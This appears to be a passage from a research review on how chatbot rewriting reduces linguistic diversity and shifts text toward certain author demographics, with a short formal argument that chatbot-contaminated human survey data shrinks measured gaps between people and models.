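Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured variety directly in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, using three studies that cover more than 880,000 texts. In one, they followed Reddit stories, American local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards, and calculated the variance of a writing-complexity score for each month. This variance is high when authors differ greatly in how complex their writing is.

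After ChatGPT appeared, the variance fell relative to its earlier trend in the abstracts, Reddit and the news. It had already been falling in the abstracts, where the decline became almost three times as steep. Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of text that a detector labelled as AI-written predicted later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and Reddit, but not for the news. The Reddit result is shaky because the test used 20 months of past values from each series, which left few data points to check it against.

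An experiment gives better evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit texts written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them. They report that rewriting reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50% while largely preserving the meaning. The main comparison used two prompts, and the reduction was statistically significant in 10 of its 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text. In one of the other two, where Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

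Rewriting made the texts less varied and also shifted them towards a particular kind of author. Classifiers trained on the originals were worse at predicting an author's age, sex or politics from the rewritten versions, though they still did better than chance. Their mistakes tended to go in one direction, such as taking Republican authors for Democrats and younger authors for older ones.

The models in this experiment are several generations old, and rewriting every text is an extreme case. If only some writers use a chatbot, variety across the group could fall less, or could rise as long as the edited and unedited texts differ. People may also react against the models. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, studies how writers avoid words that readers associate with AI.

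### A moving human baseline

These changes make it harder to tell how far models are from the human distribution. Suppose researchers collect answers from people, but a share *m* of the answers really comes from chatbots. If *P* is the distribution of people's own answers and *Q* is the chatbots', the researchers will observe

*P*′ = (1 − *m*)*P* + *mQ*

The difference between the chatbots and this apparent human distribution is *Q* − *P*′ = (1 − *m*)(*Q* − *P*), so every gap shrinks by the share *m*. In Parikh's comparison, 31% of students and 95% of models named oak. If 30% of the students' answers had come from chatbots, 50% of those answers would have named oak. The gap would have fallen from 64 to 45 percentage points even though neither students' nor models' preferences had changed.

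Schaeffer and colleagues had to abandon their human data for this reason. Supervised in-person tests would stop people from pasting in a chatbot's answer, but they might still have picked up its vocabulary. If people come to prefer the models' words, the gap between people and models really has narrowed, because people have moved towards the models.

Older data, such as the student survey in Parikh's comparison, avoid both problems, but some of their differences from today's models may reflect two decades of ordinary change. Text from just before ChatGPT is more recent, but models have probably trained on much of it. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare the models with old and new human answers to the same prompts, and record how much each new participant uses chatbots.
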